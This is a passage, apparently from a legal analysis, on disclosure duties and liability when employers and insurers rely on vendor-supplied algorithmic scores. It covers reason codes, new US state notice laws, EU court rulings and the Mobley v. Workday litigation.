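For renewals, the Court said insurers should compare the new price with the previous one. If the customer who paid $1,150 pays the same next year, Corrie does not have to notify her again, but it must if a worse score raises her premium to $1,190.

### How vendors produce reason codes

State insurance laws often require more than the FCRA when the score uses credit history. Many follow a model act from the National Conference of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, that requires insurers to describe up to four main factors behind an adverse action. A phrase such as "poor credit history" is too general. Insurers may use standard explanations from vendors, which usually come as reason codes, numbers that each stand for a ready-made phrase. For example, "07" might mean "frequent hard braking".

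A vendor chooses the codes by measuring where a person lost points. Suppose Corrie's vendor uses a simple points table, and Maria Lopez scores 62.

| Factor | Most points possible | Typical driver | Maria | Maria's loss against the maximum | Maria's loss against a typical driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 30 | 26 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Mileage | 25 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Night trips | 20 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
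| Speeding | 25 | 24 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 62 | 38 | 18 |

If the vendor reports two reasons, comparing Maria with the maximum gives braking and mileage, while comparing her with a typical driver gives braking and night trips. Both lists are accurate, but mileage does not explain why she pays more than most people, because she drives as much as a typical customer. US lending rules let lenders compare a rejected borrower with either all applicants or those who only just passed. For a model that isn't a points table, a vendor can rank the factors by their Shapley values instead.

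Even well-chosen reasons can be useless to the person who gets them. "Frequent hard braking" is true of Maria's file, but she needs a dated list of the events to work out that her son was driving on those days. The reason also explains only the vendor's score, not Corrie's price. If Corrie charges everyone who scores between 60 and 70 the same, Maria could raise her score by seven points by braking more gently and still pay the same price.

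The same problem arises in hiring. A code for "limited recent experience" could mean that the applicant has been out of work for eight months, or that the vendor never received the records of her last job. She might explain the gap in the first case and should dispute the file in the second, but she cannot tell from the code which case applies.

### When the vendor supplies only a number

Without reason codes, Corrie can still tell a customer several useful things. It knows the score and its own pricing rules, so it could write:

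> We used a driving score from a company called [vendor]. Your score was 62 out of 100. Your premium is $1,150 a year. Without the score, it would have been $1,100. We do not know what lowered your score. You have 60 days to ask [vendor] for a free copy of your file, and you can dispute anything in it that is wrong.

This notice would satisfy the FCRA if it also included the vendor's contact details and a statement that the vendor did not make the decision. It would be more informative than the law requires, because the Act does not make Corrie disclose the 62 or the $50. Without that disclosure, Maria might never see her score, since the vendor can leave predictive scores out of the file it shows her.

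Corrie should not use a surrogate model to guess the missing reasons, because the model could attribute lost points to night trips when the vendor deducted them for mileage. If Maria then stopped driving at night, she would be acting on a false explanation.

Tarnbrook can tell a rejected applicant that it interviewed people who scored 3 or more and that she scored 2.5. The cut-off may matter as much as anything in her application, because with fewer applicants Tarnbrook might have interviewed everyone above 2. But it cannot tell her why she got 2.5. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act holds lenders to a stricter standard. It entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons, which a lender cannot give if it receives only a score.

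### The newer state laws

Four states have adopted notice duties that apply to purchased hiring scores. They differ in how they treat insurers and in how they treat scores that the FCRA already covers.

| Law | In force from | What an employer must tell applicants | Insurance prices | Scores that are consumer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Before use, the purpose, the data that affect the result, how the tool works and any right to opt out or appeal. On request, how it produced her result | Not covered | Exempt as far as the FCRA regulates them |
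| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Before use, that it uses an automated tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, the tool's role, how to learn more and her rights | Most insurers count as compliant | Covered |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | That it uses AI in the decision | Not covered | No exemption |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | 1 October 2027 | The purpose, the tool's trade name, the kinds of data and how the tool assesses them | Not covered | No exemption in Epstein Becker Green's account |

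California's rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for an association of privacy professionals, human involvement counts only if a person knows how to interpret the score, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If Tarnbrook's software rejects everyone below 3, nobody does this, and the rules apply. If recruiters read every application and sometimes interview people with low scores, the rules probably don't apply. If a recruiter reads down a ranked list and stops after 500 names, the other 9,500 applicants could argue that only the software assessed them.

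Where the rules apply, an applicant can ask for her score and an explanation of how the tool used her information to produce it. The business must also let people opt out or appeal to a human. According to Zweifel-Keegan, this requirement does not apply to a hiring tool used only to assess ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. Tarnbrook would therefore need the results of its validation and discrimination tests before it could refuse an opt-out. A score that predicts who will quit within a year might not qualify for the exemption, because staying in a job is different from being able to do it.

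California's privacy act exempts personal data to the extent that the FCRA regulates its use, so the outcome of *Kistler v. Eightfold* could affect which notices employers owe applicants. If match scores are consumer reports, employers must follow the FCRA but may owe no California notice about them. Otherwise, the California notice applies, and applicants could get a better explanation than they would under the FCRA.

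The Illinois law clearly requires employers to give notice but provides little detail about what the notice should contain. In May 2026 the state proposed that employers name the product and its developer, and describe its purpose, the kinds of data used, and the decisions and jobs affected. It withdrew the proposal on 2 June. Epstein Becker Green suggests using the withdrawn text as a guide, which is cautious advice but would not protect an employer if the final rules required more. Connecticut's law, by contrast, lists what the notice must contain. Until the end of 2027, the state's attorney general must give employers a chance to correct a violation before taking formal action.

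These three laws don't cover Corrie's premiums, but all three can apply to Corrie as an employer. If Corrie used a match score to hire claims handlers, it would have to notify applicants in Illinois, as a retailer would.

### Colorado's act and its draft rules

Colorado first passed a broader law, a 2024 act that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to assess those systems' effects. Colorado never enforced it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing among other things that the act compelled speech. The US Justice Department joined the case and, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, argued that the act violated equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination.

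On 27 April a federal court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The lawsuit was still pending when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it around the start of September, and the firm expected that xAI could file a new challenge within 28 days of the state's final rules. Because the new act has no general duty to prevent discrimination, much less of it would be open to an equal-protection challenge. A challenger could still argue that the notices are compelled speech.

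The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a score that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome. Tarnbrook can give the advance notice of the score's use by posting it prominently where people apply. After rejecting an applicant, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the score's role in it. It must also tell the applicant how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data used. She can ask to correct factual errors, though not the score itself, and to have a person reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable.

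The act's definitions include insurance among the decisions it covers, but another part of the act treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to the state's existing law on outside data and predictive models. So Corrie would not owe a Colorado customer the 30-day disclosure about her premium unless the state's insurance commissioner adopted a similar requirement. The exemption does not cover Corrie's own hiring.

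The act does not mention reasons for a rejection, but the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed in August 2026, would require them. Under this draft, an employer would have to state the principal reasons specifically, disclose any score among them, and identify the data behind it. If a low score leads to automatic rejection, the employer would have to disclose that too. Tarnbrook might write that it rejected an applicant because an automated system scored her 2.5 out of 5 based on her employment history, and that it automatically rejects applicants who score below 3.

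That would be a large improvement on the FCRA notice, but the draft lets employers count fairly vague reasons as specific. One of its examples of an adequate reason is the applicant's "credit score and length of employment". An applicant given this reason still doesn't know what lowered her credit score or how long a period of employment would have been enough.

The draft is much stricter about licensees that know nothing. An employer that cannot explain how a tool used someone's data, or the main reasons for its result, does not comply. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool for Colorado decisions if its vendor cannot supply those reasons. The act lets an employer withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it has done so, but this would probably not help Tarnbrook, because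 an employer that has only a number has no explanation to withhold.

Colorado's act also requires the vendor to give an employer the information it reasonably needs for its notice, and to tell the employer if it holds anything back. This makes the demand on employers more reasonable. The August draft adds that a vendor with trade secrets must still provide enough information without revealing them, and reason codes would be one way to do that.

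### Naming the data brokers

The most disputed part of Colorado's draft rules concerns where the data came from. In August the state proposed that employers name every source, including data brokers, intermediaries and the original source. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the revised draft of 6 October still requires names and presumes that an employer knows which sources its vendor used.

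Crenshaw argues that employers should be allowed to list categories such as "public records", because the act refers to "types, categories, and sources" of data and would not need the word "categories" if every source had to be named. This argument is weak, because an employer can give both the category of data, such as "employment history", and its source, such as The Work Number. A better objection to naming every source is that even the vendor may not know who first collected the data. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked for a narrower exception that would allow categories where tracing each source is not feasible.

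The presumption that employers know the sources is also hard to reconcile with the act, which requires them to disclose sources only to the extent that the vendor has given them the information. A rule requiring employers to name the sources they know, and to say when they don't know them, would fit the act better and be more useful to applicants than categories. An applicant who learns that a wrong job title came from The Work Number can dispute it there, but if she is told only "employment databases," she won't know where to dispute it.

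Under Colorado's August draft rules, an applicant could get specific reasons if her score was not a consumer report, but none if it was. Colorado's act lets creditors send a single notice if it contains everything that the act and the FCRA require, and the draft gives employers a similar option. If Tarnbrook sends an FCRA notice within 30 days, it has to add information about the tool, its data sources and the applicant's rights, but not the principal reasons. The final rules, which the act requires by 1 January 2027, could fix this by requiring reasons in both cases.

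Employers also disagree with the state about when a score has influenced a decision. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, the August draft presumes that it has if the decision-maker reviewed the score and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that a trained recruiter might have reached the same conclusion without the score. That can happen, but Tarnbrook could rebut the presumption with records made at the time, such as a recruiter's notes on the application. Without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking when he saw "2.5".

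### The European rulings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, generally forbids companies to make fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. People subject to such decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

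In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) on who makes the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

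The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies might have avoided having to explain the refusal, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision. US law leaves almost the same gap when the vendor gives Tarnbrook only a number.

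Suppose Tarnbrook used its score in Germany. If its software rejected everyone below 3, Tarnbrook would clearly be drawing strongly on the score, and the vendor would have made an automated decision. If recruiters read all the applications and interviewed 600 of the 9,000 people below 3, Tarnbrook could argue that it did not draw strongly on the score. If they interviewed four, that argument would be difficult to believe, even if a recruiter formally approved every rejection. Who owes the applicant an explanation also depends on the vendor's role. SCHUFA runs its own database and decides how to use it, but a vendor that only ranks CVs on Tarnbrook's instructions may be acting on Tarnbrook's behalf, in which case Tarnbrook would owe the explanation.

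*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case of the woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract, concerned what that explanation must contain. The Court held in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

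For example, the vendor of the tool that deducts half a point for a gap of more than six months in an applicant's work history could tell a rejected applicant, "Our records show an eight-month gap. If it had been under six months, you would have scored 3 instead of 2.5." Tarnbrook could add that it interviews everyone who scores 3. The applicant would then learn what the vendor believes about her and that the gap decided the outcome, neither of which she could learn from a reason code for "employment history". She could object if she was working during those months.

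This kind of explanation works best when one change would have been enough. An applicant who scored 1 might have needed a different degree, four more years of experience and no gap. The vendor could choose which of many combinations of changes to give her, picking one that sounds reasonable and leaves out a factor that would embarrass it. The Court's standard should discourage this because the explanation has to reflect how the company used her data. However, the applicant cannot tell by herself whether it does.

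The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would endanger a company's trade secrets. Instead, a court or data-protection authority examines the claimed secret, weighs the company's interest against the person's, and decides how much she can see. Tarnbrook's vendor could therefore keep its source code from an applicant but could not refuse to explain anything by calling the whole method confidential. Colorado's act favours companies more because it lets the employer withhold a secret after telling the applicant that it is doing so, with no automatic review by anyone else.

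### Gaming and overload

Companies object that explanations help people cheat. Crenshaw argues that even a disclosed score could help someone work out how a model operates and commit fraud or copy it. The risk depends on how much a company discloses and to how many people. If a score uses 10 inputs with fixed weights and a starting value, 11 exact scores with suitably different inputs are enough to calculate the formula. An applicant receives only one score, but a competitor that collected hundreds of customers' scores and files could learn much more about the formula, and rounding the scores would only slow it down.

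Whether people can game a score once they understand it depends mainly on the inputs. An applicant who learns that a tool counts mentions of "inventory" can add the word to her CV without learning anything about inventory, but she can't as easily change the dates in a former employer's payroll records. A driver might brake more gently, which Corrie should want, or leave her phone at home on night trips. If a score stops working when people know what it measures, that is a reason to verify the inputs or choose ones that are harder to fake, but a weak reason to keep people uninformed. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, and Colorado's act excludes fraud prevention from the decisions it covers.

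The other objection, which the Supreme Court took seriously in *Safeco*, is that people stop reading notices when they get too many. Colorado's August draft would make this worse by requiring employers to send each disclosure by two methods where possible. If Tarnbrook had both an email and a postal address for 9,000 rejected Colorado applicants, it would have to send 18,000 messages. SIFMA asked the state to drop this requirement and let companies deliver the disclosures the way they already deliver federal notices. That seems right, since a second copy of a vague letter gives the applicant no new information.

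But a company can send fewer messages without giving fewer reasons. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in Colorado, argues that people cannot use a right to human review unless they can identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Tarnbrook could put the score, the cut-off and the one or two facts that mattered most on the first page, and link to the full list of data and sources. Applicants who do not care could stop after a few lines, while anyone who sees an eight-month gap that never happened would know what to dispute and whom to contact.

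## Working out who is liable and what a contract can shift

A rejected applicant who learns that she scored 2.5 may want to sue, but several companies contributed to her rejection. A data broker sold her work history, the vendor computed the score, and Tarnbrook Stores set the cut-off of 3. Each company owes her different duties, and the contracts between them affect who ends up paying.

### Claims against each company

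| Company | Main claims | Who can bring them |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Discrimination; missing FCRA permission or copies of reports | Applicants and government agencies |
| Insurer | Unfairly discriminatory prices; missing FCRA notices | Mostly government agencies; customers where a statute lets them sue |
| Vendor | Discrimination, if it acts as the employer's agent; breaches of the FCRA, if its score is a consumer report | Applicants, customers and government agencies |
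| | Breach of contract | The licensee |
| Broker | Careless record linkage, if the FCRA covers it; deceptive or unlawful sales of data | People in its files and government agencies |
| | Breach of contract | The vendor |

The licensee is the obvious target for a lawsuit because it made the decision and the applicant knows its name. A broker that only sells records is much harder to sue for discrimination. In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on vendors' liability, Chang (2026) argues that a company that supplies a database without scoring or filtering anyone takes no part in the hiring decision.

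Tarnbrook usually has no contract with the broker either. If the broker falsely promised the vendor that people had agreed to the use of their data, Tarnbrook has to claim against the vendor, which then has to claim against the broker. Tarnbrook can recover only what its contract with the vendor promises, even if the broker promised the vendor more.

### How a disparate-impact claim works

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). A claim against Tarnbrook would follow these steps.

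1. The applicant shows a significant gap between groups. For Tarnbrook's job A, she could point to selection rates of 80% for group X and 60% for group Y.
2. She identifies the practice she is challenging, such as rejecting everyone who scores below 3.
3. She shows that this practice caused the gap. If group Y did worse because of a separate typing test, her claim against the score fails.
4. Tarnbrook can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men, so it is lawful only if the work requires it.
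5. If Tarnbrook succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that it refused a less discriminatory alternative.

Tarnbrook can try to prove business necessity without seeing inside the model. Its own study of 400 hires found a correlation of 0.20 between scores and managers' ratings, which is some evidence that the score relates to the job. But the applicant's lawyers can object that the study doesn't show whether the vendor has since changed the model, or whether an input such as commute length produces most of the gap and hardly any of the predictive value. If it does, Tarnbrook did not need that input. Because Tarnbrook has the burden of proof, any question it cannot answer about the model counts against it.

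A secret model can also make the applicant's case easier. She normally has to identify the particular practice she is challenging, but Title VII lets her challenge the whole decision-making process as one practice if she shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. If Tarnbrook cannot find out how the vendor combines work history, skills and commute length, it will struggle to argue that she should have challenged only one of them.

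The defence is easier to establish in age cases. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, an employer needs to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not lose just because a less discriminatory alternative existed.

Someone who wins a disparate-impact claim under Title VII can recover lost pay and legal fees, and a court can order the employer to change its practice. Damages for distress and punitive damages require proof of intentional discrimination.

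### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on whether applicants can sue a vendor for discrimination began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. He did not sue any of the employers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been turned down for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

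In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday but let him amend it. Her order of 12 July 2024, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that if agents were not covered, employers could escape liability by handing hiring to someone else.

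The ruling depended on Mobley's allegation that Workday's tools themselves recommended some candidates and rejected others, a job employers have traditionally done. If Workday had only applied rules that employers wrote, it would have been no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date and drop those over 40.

*California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, by Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, describes the claims that failed. The claim that Workday was an employment agency failed because Mobley had not alleged that it found workers for employers. The claims of intentional discrimination failed because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them.

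Mobley's run of rejections helped make his claim plausible, but it would be weak evidence at a trial. If one applicant in 25 got past the first screening, about 1.7% of people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time by chance (0.96¹⁰⁰), or about 17,000 in every million. To prove disparate impact, Mobley needs data on how other applicants did.

### The age collective

In a collective action, people with similar claims can sue together, but each must choose to join. On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide collective for the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

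A person belongs only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but the judge left the parties to work out whether a "good" rating would.

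Workday argued that its customers used different features and that applicants had different qualifications. It also said that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, so the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge answered that everyone in the collective shared the question of whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, and that the number of people allegedly harmed was no reason not to tell them about the case.

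At this stage, the judge mainly considered whether the allegations were plausible, and the only direct effect of approval was that applicants would receive a notice inviting them to join. According to Chang, in July 2025 the judge added to the case two features, Spotlight and Fetch, from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024.

Workday then argued that the ADEA protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. According to HR Dive, the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had agreed, while a judge in the district where Mobley sued had rejected that position in 2017. Judge Lin also rejected it, on 6 March 2026. Epstein Becker Green explain that Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the law. Workday also cited *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings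 of unclear statutes.

Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on", which is fair because the order left the age claim unchanged. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026), but Workday can raise the argument again after a final judgment. Until a higher court settles the question, an older applicant's rights depend partly on where she sues. Federal courts in Illinois and Florida, for example, must follow the appeals courts that exclude applicants.

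### Who has the evidence

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need applicants' scores, their ages or races, and the outcomes of their applications. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract term behind the decision, which says that the customer owns its content. The contract lets Workday produce the data if a court orders it to, but the judge held that this did not give Workday legal control of the data.

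A year earlier, Judge Lin had mentioned the same exception as a reason to think that Workday could reach the data to notify applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some customers that received subpoenas said the plaintiffs should ask Workday. The vendor and the employer can therefore each send an applicant to the other. A licensee that owns its applicants' data should expect subpoenas even if nobody has sued it.

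The judge also held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the company had tested Candidate Skills Match to get legal advice. The judge held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet.

Law firms disagree about how much the ruling protects. Houston Harbaugh says the privilege covers the data, code and results of the tests, while Epstein Becker Green says factual data about the tools' performance remain open to discovery. The two accounts may be compatible, because the applications and scores also exist outside the lawyers' test files, mostly in the customers' accounts. The plaintiffs did win one request, so Workday, which uses its own tools to hire staff, must produce the workforce records it compiled for federal agencies.

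The ruling gives vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers and keep the results from customers, since sharing them could waive legal privilege. Tarnbrook should therefore ask for a separate test that it can show to a court. Tarnbrook faces the same choice about its own tests, because it could not easily keep a test secret and also rely on it as a defence.

### California law and the motion to break up the collective

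On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that applicants outside California could sue Workday under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at the hearing she had called Workday's contrary argument "odd" because it seemed to make the company subject to the laws of every state and country where people apply. Under the California Supreme Court's 2023 *Raines* decision, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs need not first prove a case against each employer. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, note that the ruling could reach other companies that run hiring tools from California.

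The judge also let one plaintiff pursue a disability claim alleging that hiring tools can detect proxies for illness, such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example. A tool that deducts half a point for a gap of more than six months could penalize someone who spent eight months in treatment. The judge dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, and she did not rule on its merits.

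The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes for their race, sex, age and disability claims. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) also reports the motion, and both articles give a hearing date of 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, members of the collective would have to sue individually, and few people can afford to do that over a job they might not have got anyway.

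Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the vast majority of the people who joined the case. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. These are serious gaps in an age discrimination case, although the plaintiffs could not get the customers' data from Workday.

Workday also makes a weaker argument. It says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applications end that way, and people who got the job had less reason to join the lawsuit. Finding out whether the features matter would require comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

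No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which laws apply, who can sue together and what evidence each side must produce. Workday says the claims are false and its technology looks only at job qualifications. Even if it does, the tools could have a disparate impact, because qualifications can be proxies for protected traits. The plaintiffs have not yet proved that the tools have such an impact.

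### The vendors' case

In its November filing, Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions the plaintiffs challenge. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which features to turn on and whom to interview. Such a vendor may not know whether a recruiter followed a score, and it usually knows less than the employer about what the job requires. If it were liable for all its customers' decisions, one disputed feature could lead to claims worth many times what it had earned from it.

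Chang argues that liability should depend on how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. If Tarnbrook's software rejects everyone below 3, the vendor is an agent. If recruiters can overrule the score, the answer depends on how often they do, much as it does under the European *SCHUFA* ruling. If they overrule it regularly, the vendor has a better argument that it only supplied advice.

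This test is sensible, but under it a vendor could be the agent of one employer and not of another that used identical software, because the two employers' recruiters behaved differently. That supports Workday's argument that a court would have to examine its role job by job, which would be very difficult in a case covering hundreds of employers.

Vendors can also argue that they are not agents, because an agent has to work under someone's control and an employer cannot control a model it cannot see. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it, and lists the employer's powers to end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results, and overrule individual decisions. The power to end the contract is weak evidence of control, since customers have it over any supplier. The power to change settings and overrule results is better evidence,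 though its strength depends on the product. Tarnbrook can choose its own cut-off, for example, but it cannot tell the vendor to stop penalising gaps in employment.

Chang also doubts that liability would ruin the industry, because staffing agencies and recruiters have long faced it. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a biased recruiter affects the people he deals with, while a fault in a vendor's model can affect applicants to every employer that uses it. Vendors therefore face larger claims, but applicants also have a stronger reason to sue the only company that can fix the fault.

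### The federal retreat and state law

While Mobley's case has moved forward, the federal government has turned against the disparate-impact theory behind it. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. The agency cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law.

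The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, would also make the employer's defence much easier. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the opinion as requiring only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Justice Department lists aptitude tests and criminal-background checks among the practices employers could use. Under the opinion's standard, Tarnbrook might win by showing that a score helps its recruiters get through 10,000 applications.

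That reading is hard to reconcile with the statute. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court weakened the defence by requiring only that a practice serve an employer's legitimate goals in a significant way. Congress rejected that standard in 1991 and required a practice to be job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The opinion's standard seems even easier to meet than the one Congress rejected.

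National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims. It binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. An applicant has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but she can sue even if the agency does nothing. Applicants may lose little at first, since the EEOC had brought no AI lawsuit of its own even before the executive order, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But they have lost a supporter with money and expertise, and defendants will quote the opinion in court.

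The opinion also makes it harder for employers to decide whether to test for bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that tests its score for racial disparities and then changes the score could face a claim that the change itself was discriminatory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because of their racial pattern, without strong evidence that using them would have been unlawful. Tarnbrook can reduce this risk by comparing several scores before it adopts one, because no applicant would lose a result they had already earned.

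States have kept or extended their own rules. California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. According to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026), they keep employers responsible for discriminatory results from a vendor's tool. The regulations also define an agent as someone who performs for an employer "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. This definition is close to Judge Lin's reasoning in 2024, so a vendor serving California employers will find it harder to argue that it only makes the tool.

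Under the same regulations, agencies hearing a complaint can consider whether anyone tested the tool for bias. A test does not excuse discrimination, but an employer that never ran one will have a harder time defending itself. Connecticut similarly lets courts consider such tests, though it bars employers from using the tool itself as a defense. Texas's AI law requires proof of intent, so an unequal result alone does not violate it, but a Texas employer can still face a disparate-impact claim under Title VII.

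### Why insurers remain answerable

Title VII covers employment, so it does not apply to the prices Corrie Mutual charges customers. State insurance law generally forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and the duty falls on the insurer because it holds the licence and uses the rates. If Corrie's pricing rules add $50 for a low driving score, Corrie has to justify the $50, even though the vendor chose the formula. A regulator who finds the price unlawful can act against Corrie without deciding whether the vendor did anything wrong.

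The NAIC applied this principle to AI in a model bulletin it adopted in December 2023, which about half the states have since issued. Insurers' decisions have to comply with insurance law whether a person or an AI system makes them. Regulators in those states also expect insurers to check outside suppliers of data and models and, where appropriate, to obtain audit rights and a promise to cooperate with regulators.

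"Unfairly discriminatory" usually means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. That is narrower than disparate impact. A score that predicts claims equally well for every group could therefore comply with state rating law while raising one group's average premium.

Home insurance is partly an exception, because customers can also use the federal Fair Housing Act. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in December 2022, Black homeowners allege, based partly on a survey of about 800 customers, that the insurer's fraud-detection algorithms subjected their insurance claims to more checks and delays than those of white homeowners. They sued State Farm, although they say outside companies supplied some of its technology. In September 2023 a federal judge in Chicago dismissed part of the lawsuit but let a disparate-impact claim proceed to discovery, when the parties exchange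 evidence. The judge did not decide whether the algorithms discriminated.

### Terms to negotiate before licensing a score

A licensee can use its contract to get information as well as money. The exact wording matters, because a vendor can agree to a term in principle and then limit it until it gives almost no protection.

| Term | Useful version | Version that gives little protection |
|---|---|---|
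| Warranty about data | The vendor promises that the attached list of sources is complete and that it may lawfully use each one for hiring or insurance | The vendor promises this only "to its knowledge", when it does not know who first collected the data |
| Audit rights | An independent auditor can test the live system once a year and after a complaint | Tarnbrook may read a summary of a test that the vendor chose |
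| Model changes | The vendor gives 60 days' notice, and Tarnbrook can keep the old version while it tests the new one | The vendor may update the model at any time |
| Disputes | The vendor supplies the inputs, model version and reasons within 10 days, including after the contract ends | The vendor offers "reasonable assistance" at its usual hourly rate |

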